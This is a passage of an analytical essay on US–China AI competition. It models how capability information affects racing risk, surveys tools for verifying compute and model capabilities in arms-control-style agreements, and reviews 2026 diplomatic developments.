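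Even if proof were free and governments were well informed, unravelling would fail if states wanted to look weak. It normally starts with the strongest states, which reveal their capabilities so that others don't mistake them for weaker ones. But a state that fears a preventive strike, or has agreed to limit its AI systems, wants to show that it has no hidden lead. The weakest states would then have to speak first, and they couldn't prove their weakness, because a failed test can't prove that a model lacks an ability and no document can prove that a company has no other model. A government that is a year ahead could therefore issue the same denial as one with no lead.

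### How information affects a race

Emery-Xu and colleagues examine whether a race for a dangerous technology would be safer if states could learn each other's capabilities. In their model, two states compete to build a technology that could cause a disaster harming both equally. Before the first atomic test, for example, the physicist Edward Teller feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

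Each state has a research capability x, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and μ. It chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and every unit of safety costs it a unit of performance:

k = x − s

State 1's chance of winning the race is

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably better performance wins. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. At m = 6, a state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. The term η is enmity. At η = 1, a state regards its rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

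The two states may know nothing about either side's capability (no information), each may know only its own (private information), or each may know both capabilities (public information).

The calculations are simplest when the better performer always wins. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) solved this version, which Emery-Xu and colleagues later generalised. The table applies the 2013 formulas to two competitors.

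| Enmity (η) | Range of capability (μ) | Disaster risk, no information | Disaster risk, private information | Disaster risk, public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 21% |

A race is safest when neither state knows whether it is ahead or behind. Neither can then tell whether cutting corners would help, and each knows that its rival can't tell either. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that having no information is always at least as safe as having private information, but they regard complete ignorance as unrealistic because states usually have some idea of their own abilities.

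Whether private or public information is riskier depends on μ. With private information, a state takes big risks only if its own capability is low, so a dangerous winner emerges only when both states are weak. With public information, the danger arises when the two states are close in capability, whether they are weak or strong. As μ increases and the range of capability widens, the chance that both states are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close. Public information is therefore riskier once μ exceeds about 1.67 at η = 0.5, or about 1.44 at η = 0.9. At η = 1, it is riskier whenever μ is above 1, and below that the two are equally risky.

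Public information is safer when luck plays a larger part. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated races with η = 0.9 and μ = 1.44 and found public information safer when decisiveness (m) was below about 6 and riskier above that. As luck starts to matter more, states that know they are level raise their safety quickly, while states that know only their own capability hardly change. As m approaches zero, cutting corners gains nothing, so both states choose full safety whatever they know. The disadvantage of public information doesn't grow without limit, even in this simulation. If the better performer always wins, the 2013 formulas put the risk at about 49% with either public or private information.

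It is hard to say how decisive an AI race would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when researchers know what their efforts will achieve. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and it sharply increased its spending. If AI developers can predict how much more capable a larger training run will make their models, their race may already be more like the bomb project in 1942 than in 1939–40.

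### Why close rivals cut corners

Suppose the better performer always wins, both states know that the leader is ahead by a gap G in capability, and the leader chooses safety s. If the laggard lets the leader win, it gets (1 − η)s. To overtake, it must choose a safety level just below s − G, which would give it about s − G. It therefore leaves the leader alone only if

s ≤ G / η

The leader must keep its safety at or below this limit to stay ahead. At η = 0.9, it can choose full safety with a gap of 0.9, but with a gap of 0.1 it has to drop to 0.11, which means an 89% chance of disaster. The laggard also chooses very little safety, although in this version it cannot use the technology.

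A state whose capability is 1 would choose a safety level of 0.53 if it didn't know its rival's capability. It would raise that to 1 if it learned that its rival was far behind, and lower it to 0.11 if it learned that its rival was just behind. Even a leader that is neither reckless nor hostile would make this cut, because it knows that its rival would otherwise find it worthwhile to cut safety and overtake.

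*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that the capability gap and the degree of hostility together affect whether the laggard takes risks. If rivals are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds back from a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

The danger grows if the loser uses its technology too, as AI developers surely would. With no information, and with η = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, each state chooses a safety level of 0.8 when only the winner's safety matters. If the loser's safety matters equally, each chooses 0.44, because more of the benefit of its caution goes to its rival, and the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 56%.

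Emery-Xu and colleagues match the model to historical cases. They use the missile race as an example of a state taking risks because it wrongly believed it was far behind, and South Africa's secret programme as an example of concealment preventing a race. Their example of close rivals with public information is the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, after which the American government revived its own delayed project, failed in December and succeeded in January. They acknowledge that satellites were much less dangerous than bombs. Also, a handful of cases chosen to illustrate a model can't test it.

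### What this means for openness in negotiations

The race model contains no negotiations, and Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements to future research. Its result on the danger of openness therefore applies only when no deal follows. In the bargaining examples, openness reduces danger, because a state that can see its rival's lead no longer gambles on a low offer.

If states race only when talks fail, the two effects can be combined. At η = 0.9 and μ = 2, public information raises the risk of disaster in a race from 30% to 38%, so openness reduces the overall risk if it prevents at least about a fifth of the failures. At μ = 4, it would have to prevent nearly two-thirds of them. In the main example, with a possible advantage of 0.10, it prevented all of them. But if the talks concern something else, such as trade or territory, and the AI race continues whatever the outcome, openness adds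 to the risk of disaster without making a race less likely.

Secrecy can also make agreements about the race itself harder to reach and keep. Armstrong and colleagues observe that it can interfere with building trust. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leadership are high, such a pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of gap between them, so states that misjudge the gap could miss a workable deal or sign one that won't last.

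The size of the lead also affects whether disclosure is worthwhile. Revealing a lead below the 4.3-month threshold does little to help the negotiations, and in a decisive race it may let two rivals learn how close they are. A longer lead is more likely to make the talks fail if it stays hidden. If it is revealed, the laggard may stop racing, unless it decides to strike first.

States may therefore want to reveal long leads and keep quiet about short ones, but if both sides followed that rule, each would infer from silence that the race was close.

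## Showing the balance without giving away secrets

To prove how strong it is, a state has to let its rival examine something, and the rival may learn more than it needs to check the claim. A government that opened a laboratory to its rival to show that its best model was only three months ahead might also reveal how to build that model.

### Why states seldom agree to inspections

Arming, like war, is a puzzle because two states could save money by agreeing on the outcome instead. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this incomplete, because a state can make its arming visible by letting inspectors in. They argue that states refuse because an inspector who can tell whether a base holds banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

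In their model, one state can arm and the other monitors it. Each round, an attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitor detects it with probability τ, which is higher when the arming state accepts inspections. The monitor offers better terms in return for restraint and withdraws them if it catches the other side cheating. Leaving out the small cost of arming, the arming state can be trusted to comply only if

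[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λT

S is the surplus from the deal, the most the monitor can offer as a reward. T is how much better off the arming state would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. If S = 0.10, T = 0.30 and λ = 0.25, the monitor has to detect two failed attempts in three.

The security requirement limits how much inspections may reveal. The monitor could use what it has learned to turn on the other state, and the arming state could expel the inspectors and arm openly. A deal is possible only if these two options together are worth no more than the whole stake. Suppose the stake is worth 1, each side could expect 0.45 if the deal ended before any inspections, and a newly armed state could expect 0.75. Expelling the inspectors gives the arming state a one-in-four chance of 0.75 and otherwise 0.45, an average of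 0.525. That leaves 0.475 for the monitor, so inspections may improve its prospects in a conflict by at most 0.025. At that limit, the monitor also has to detect three in four failed attempts to arm, because a state weakened by inspections has more to gain from arming.

At a shift of 0.01 a month, 0.025 equals two and a half months of progress. If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, as in the earlier estimate, a training method that doubled efficiency would provide about that much progress. An inspector who learned one such method at an AI laboratory could therefore make this deal impossible.

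Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Debs and Monteiro blamed wars over secret arming on poor information, which Coe and Vaynman trace to another commitment problem, because the monitor cannot promise not to exploit what it sees.

Their historical evidence begins between the world wars, when the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not aircraft or armies. Warships took years to build in open shipyards, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new battleship, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Limits on aircraft would have needed them, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production. Britain knew that inspections could work, as the Allies had supervised German disarmament after 1919. It refused to accept them itself, partly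 because France would have seen how few military supplies Britain had, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

A change in monitoring can make a deal possible, as it did in the Cold War. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze of missile forces in 1964 but succeeded a few years later, once satellites could count missile silos. Intermediate-range missiles were harder to monitor because they travelled on mobile launchers. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The eventual treaty allowed intrusive inspections at a limited set of sites. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

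Coe and Vaynman say that the rivalries they studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but the number of rivalries is small. Officials who dislike an arms limit for other reasons can also cite security concerns, so their papers may overstate how much the trade-off mattered. The missile case is stronger evidence because the two sides settled the main terms while they were still arguing about inspections.

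### Why AI is harder to inspect than missiles

A technology is harder to monitor when inspectors cannot easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and when it is widely used. Long-range missiles are easy to recognise and have few uses, and states have limited them by treaty. Nuclear technology is harder to classify, since a power programme can hide a weapons programme. But it is confined to a few kinds of facility, so many states accept intrusive inspections there. Cyber weapons are hard to recognise and depend on technology used almost everywhere, and states have hardly limited them.

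AI models resemble cyber weapons in both respects. The same model may answer customers' questions and find flaws in a foreign network, and the data centre that runs it may also serve banks, hospitals and ministries. An inspector with unrestricted access to the data centre could learn a great deal about all of them.

AI chips are closer to the nuclear case because they are physical, few companies make the best ones, and large training runs concentrate them in a small number of buildings. According to Coe and Vaynman, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. An AI agreement could likewise cover data centres but not research offices, though the monitoring would then reveal nothing about algorithms.

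### How precise the answer has to be

Fortunately, rivals don't need an exact measurement. In the one-round example, the uninformed state gambles on a low offer only if the gap between the two possible balances exceeds

hc / (1 − h)

This is 0.043 when h = 0.3 and c = 0.10. If inspections showed that the rival was either eight or twelve months ahead, the gap would be only 0.04, so the uninformed state would offer terms that suited a twelve-month lead, and talks would succeed. If it thought every lead in a range equally likely, talks could still succeed with a range ten months wide.

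This limit shrinks as a large lead seems less likely, so establishing a maximum size for the rival's lead is safer than showing that a lead is improbable.

### What each tool can show

Chip and data-centre monitoring is the most mature tool. Outsiders already estimate computing capacity from a distance, and visits could make the estimates more accurate. This gives an upper limit on the computation a state could have used. Monitoring reveals little secret information, though exact locations and layouts would help a saboteur. If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, a 20% error in counting a rival's computation equals about 0.6 months of progress, while missing a threefold gain in efficiency equals 3.9 months.

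A count of the chips on a country's territory would miss any that its companies rent abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department moved in November to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. A monitor would have to know where each data centre was and who was using it.

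Hardware guarantees would help with this. A chip, or a device attached to it, could record how much computation it had done and save a digital fingerprint of the model at intervals. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the work and check that the fingerprints matched, which would confirm the declared training runs and expose unaccounted-for chip time. The fingerprints reveal almost nothing, but repeating the work requires the model and its training data, so it would have to happen inside a sealed facility.

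Parts of this technology exist, but no two rival states have used it to verify an agreement. Neither side would readily trust chips the other had made. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build up its own chip industry, so a guarantee might have to work on two unrelated kinds of hardware. It would also have to account for nearly all of a developer's computation. If the final training run took a tenth of the total, a 10% gap in the accounts could hide a new model.

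In a stronger version, each signatory would hold a key that could halt the others' AI infrastructure. Finke (2026) describes such proposals in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* but assumes that no such system will be in place. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, the key could violate the security requirement, because a state could use it as a weapon to shut down its rival's data centres in a crisis.

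Outside evaluators stationed inside companies could learn things that chips don't record. With access to internal models and staff, they could report which unreleased models exist, roughly what those models can do and which test methods the company has already tried. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Both companies are American, and their promises don't give China the right to see anything.

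A company may cut the best evidence from what an evaluator publishes, as METR's October assessment of Anthropic showed. A foreign government might also doubt an American evaluator. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state had complied. But both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and that no spy agency had infiltrated it, as the United States reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection team in Iraq. For bargaining, the evaluator could report just a range, such as a lead of four to eight months.

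In a joint test, one state would bring a model and the other a set of tasks, and both would run on a sealed machine that released only an agreed result. The missile-factory sensor worked on the same principle. The owner would keep its model's weights secret, but the tester might give something away, because a task that involves breaking into a network can reveal which flaws the tester knows about. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of OpenAI's models are an example between friendly parties, but I know of no rival governments that have run such tests.

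The sealed machine can't show that the owner has submitted its best model. This matters little if the owner wants to prove its strength, since it gains nothing by submitting a weaker model. If the owner wants to prove it has no secret lead, the test also needs hardware records showing that no other model exists. Letting each side bring its own prompts and tools would narrow the elicitation gap but not close it.

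Each side could also agree to disclose only if the other did. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton prove that efficient deals are then possible despite private information, under conditions that are hard for states to meet. The parties must be able to verify what is disclosed and to bind themselves to rules such as "I will reveal my lead if you commit to these terms". Each must also do at least as well from the deal as it could expect by refusing. Their proof is a folk theorem, which shows only that such deals are among the possible equilibria, so the parties might not reach one. DiGiovanni and Clifton had in mind computer agents that can read each other's commitments.

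In the main example, the uninformed state averages 0.49 when it makes a low offer to a rival that may be 0.10 ahead. If it could bind itself to such a rule, offering 0.55 in return for proof of a lead and 0.45 otherwise, talks would always succeed and its average would rise to 0.52. It could raise the 0.55 offer by up to 0.10 and still do no worse than with the low offer. That leaves room to compensate a rival whose proof gives away part of its advantage.

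Governments have no way to bind themselves like this. The nearest substitute is probably a sealed machine that accepts evidence from both sides and releases its findings only when both have complied. But the machine could not control what governments did with the findings afterwards.

| Tool | Unreleased models | Elicitation gap | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and data-centre monitoring | Limits the computation available to train them | Shows nothing | Shows nothing directly |
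| Hardware guarantees | Reveal training runs that a developer has not declared | Show further training, but not what better prompts could add | Show how much computation a run used, not why it was efficient |
| Embedded evaluators | Can report that they exist and roughly what they can do | Can report what the developer has tried | Can see some methods, if the company allows it |
| Joint sealed tests | Measure the model that its owner submits | Give a better lower bound | Show only the resulting capability |
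| Conditional disclosure | Reveals whatever both sides agree to exchange | Reveals only what the owner knows | Can reveal methods, but neither side can take them back |

No tool in the table measures a secret algorithm well, but together they might put a ceiling on its value. Suppose hardware records account for a rival's computation, its secret methods are at most eight months ahead of public ones, and algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year. The rival is then at most 3.3 times as efficient as the public record suggests, which is equivalent to 4.2 months of overall progress. Adding 0.6 months for counting errors raises the ceiling to 4.8 months. That is slightly over the 4.3-month limit in the main example, but well within the ten months that a state can tolerate if it thinks every lead up to the ceiling is equally likely.

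### How treaty proposals deal with hidden progress

The most detailed draft treaty, published in 2025 by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, would limit the scale of AI training, track chips to verify the limit, and prohibit research that could lead to superintelligence. The research ban addresses hidden algorithmic progress directly, but it is the hardest part to check, because a researcher can use a small computer to develop an idea that later removes the need for a large one.

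Finke starts from the draft's limit on training computation and asks how such an agreement should end. He accepts that AI would keep improving under the limit. None of the agreements he surveyed, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, specified conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. They mainly set out what happens when one state wants to leave. He recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation founded at the start would specify the conditions for resuming development. States could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

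A fixed end date gives signatories a reason to save up improvements. Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could spend its final months preparing. Suppose a limit lasts two years, one side complies fully, and the other secretly continues its algorithmic research at half the usual speed. If efficiency normally improves sixfold a year, the second side would end up six times as efficient as the first. That is worth about 6.3 months of overall progress, above the 4.3-month limit in the main example.

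For withdrawal, Finke recommends four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. He chose this period to let signatories respond if an outsider acquired enough chips to catch up. It is less useful against a signatory with secret methods, because nobody can watch those being developed. Notice also would not spread the shift in power over four months, because a state that had stored up progress could wait until the notice expired and then use it all at once. To prevent this, an agreement would need to require a gradual exit, with the limit on computation rising in steps and monitoring continuing until the last step.

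Finke thinks it matters more that a condition accurately tracks the real danger than that it is easy to verify. He assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and would therefore accept burdensome inspections. For states mainly worried about falling behind, ease of verification probably deserves more weight than he gives it.

### Where the American and Chinese governments stand

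As of early December 2026, the United States and China have a dialogue on AI but no arrangement for showing each other what their models can do. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the first exchange, in September, as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

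The plan closest to verification is to exchange good practices for evaluating advanced models before release. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to do this, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange wouldn't reveal either side's results. But if both governments understood how much a score depends on the test setup, they would be less likely to misread each other's published figures. A joint test would also need a common method of this kind.

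At their meeting in Shenzhen later in November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Checking whether a person approved a strike might require access to military command systems, where the trade-off between transparency and security is extremely severe.

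The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade consultations, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News). AsiaOne reported that Trump and Xi would probably meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The incident channel could prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but neither government has said that the channel will carry information about ordinary progress.

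### Agreements that tolerate doubt

States that can't verify enough can still write terms that leave room for error, such as a limit with a safety margin. Suppose both sides agree that a certain amount of training computation would be dangerous with publicly known methods, and that either might be hiding eight months of efficiency gains. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, they would set the limit at about 30% of the dangerous amount. If it improves twentyfold, they would set it at about 14%. With this margin, both sides give up useful training runs even if neither has any secrets.

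An agreement could also change its terms automatically after an event that both sides can see, such as a published proof, a new data centre above a certain size or a score on a joint test. In the main example, it could give the rival 0.45 a month at first and 0.553 once the rival demonstrated a lead of 0.10. A rival that had this lead and could demonstrate it after three months would be about as well off as if it had ended the talks at once. A level rival could never trigger the increase. The uninformed state would again average 0.52, without having to guess its rival's position when it signed.

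Once the lead is public, the rival can get 0.55 by leaving, so the other state has its own reason to give it that much. The rival has to rely on the other state's promise only for the extra 0.003. But a rival that prefers to keep its lead secret won't trigger the clause. A badly chosen trigger would also cause problems. If it were a benchmark score, the choice of harness could decide whether the terms changed, as GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest.

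### Promises made before a large gain in power

Even if rival states knew each other's capabilities perfectly, they would still have a commitment problem. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider an extreme version, in which other governments fear that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI and use it to threaten their survival, and ask how the United States could credibly promise not to do this. They doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, but a rival might attack because it believed the advantage was possible.

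Patell and Guest identify two difficulties. First, a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. A president could stake the country's reputation on a promise of restraint, but an aggressive government could make the same promise, wait until it had the advantage and then break it. Voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if they benefited. Second, a government's intentions can change. A rival might believe the current president and still worry about the next one, or about how great power would change the current one.

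The American government could also try to make the feared action difficult or impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. One option they describe is hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities. They consider some of the stronger measures speculative because those measures depend on future technology. When a rival is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, Patell and Guest think only major policy changes combined with technical breakthroughs might make the promise credible.

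Patell and Guest find that restraint is easier to demonstrate when rivals are uncertain, which complicates the case for openness. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would reach it first, and a 20% chance that the United States would then use it to threaten the rival's survival. Together, these put the danger to the rival's survival at 5%. If inspections proved that the advantage was real and that the United States was about to have it, the danger would rise to 20%. A rival that would strike at 10% would therefore hold back before the inspections but not afterwards, unless the United States could also halve the rival's estimate of the chance that it would make such a threat.
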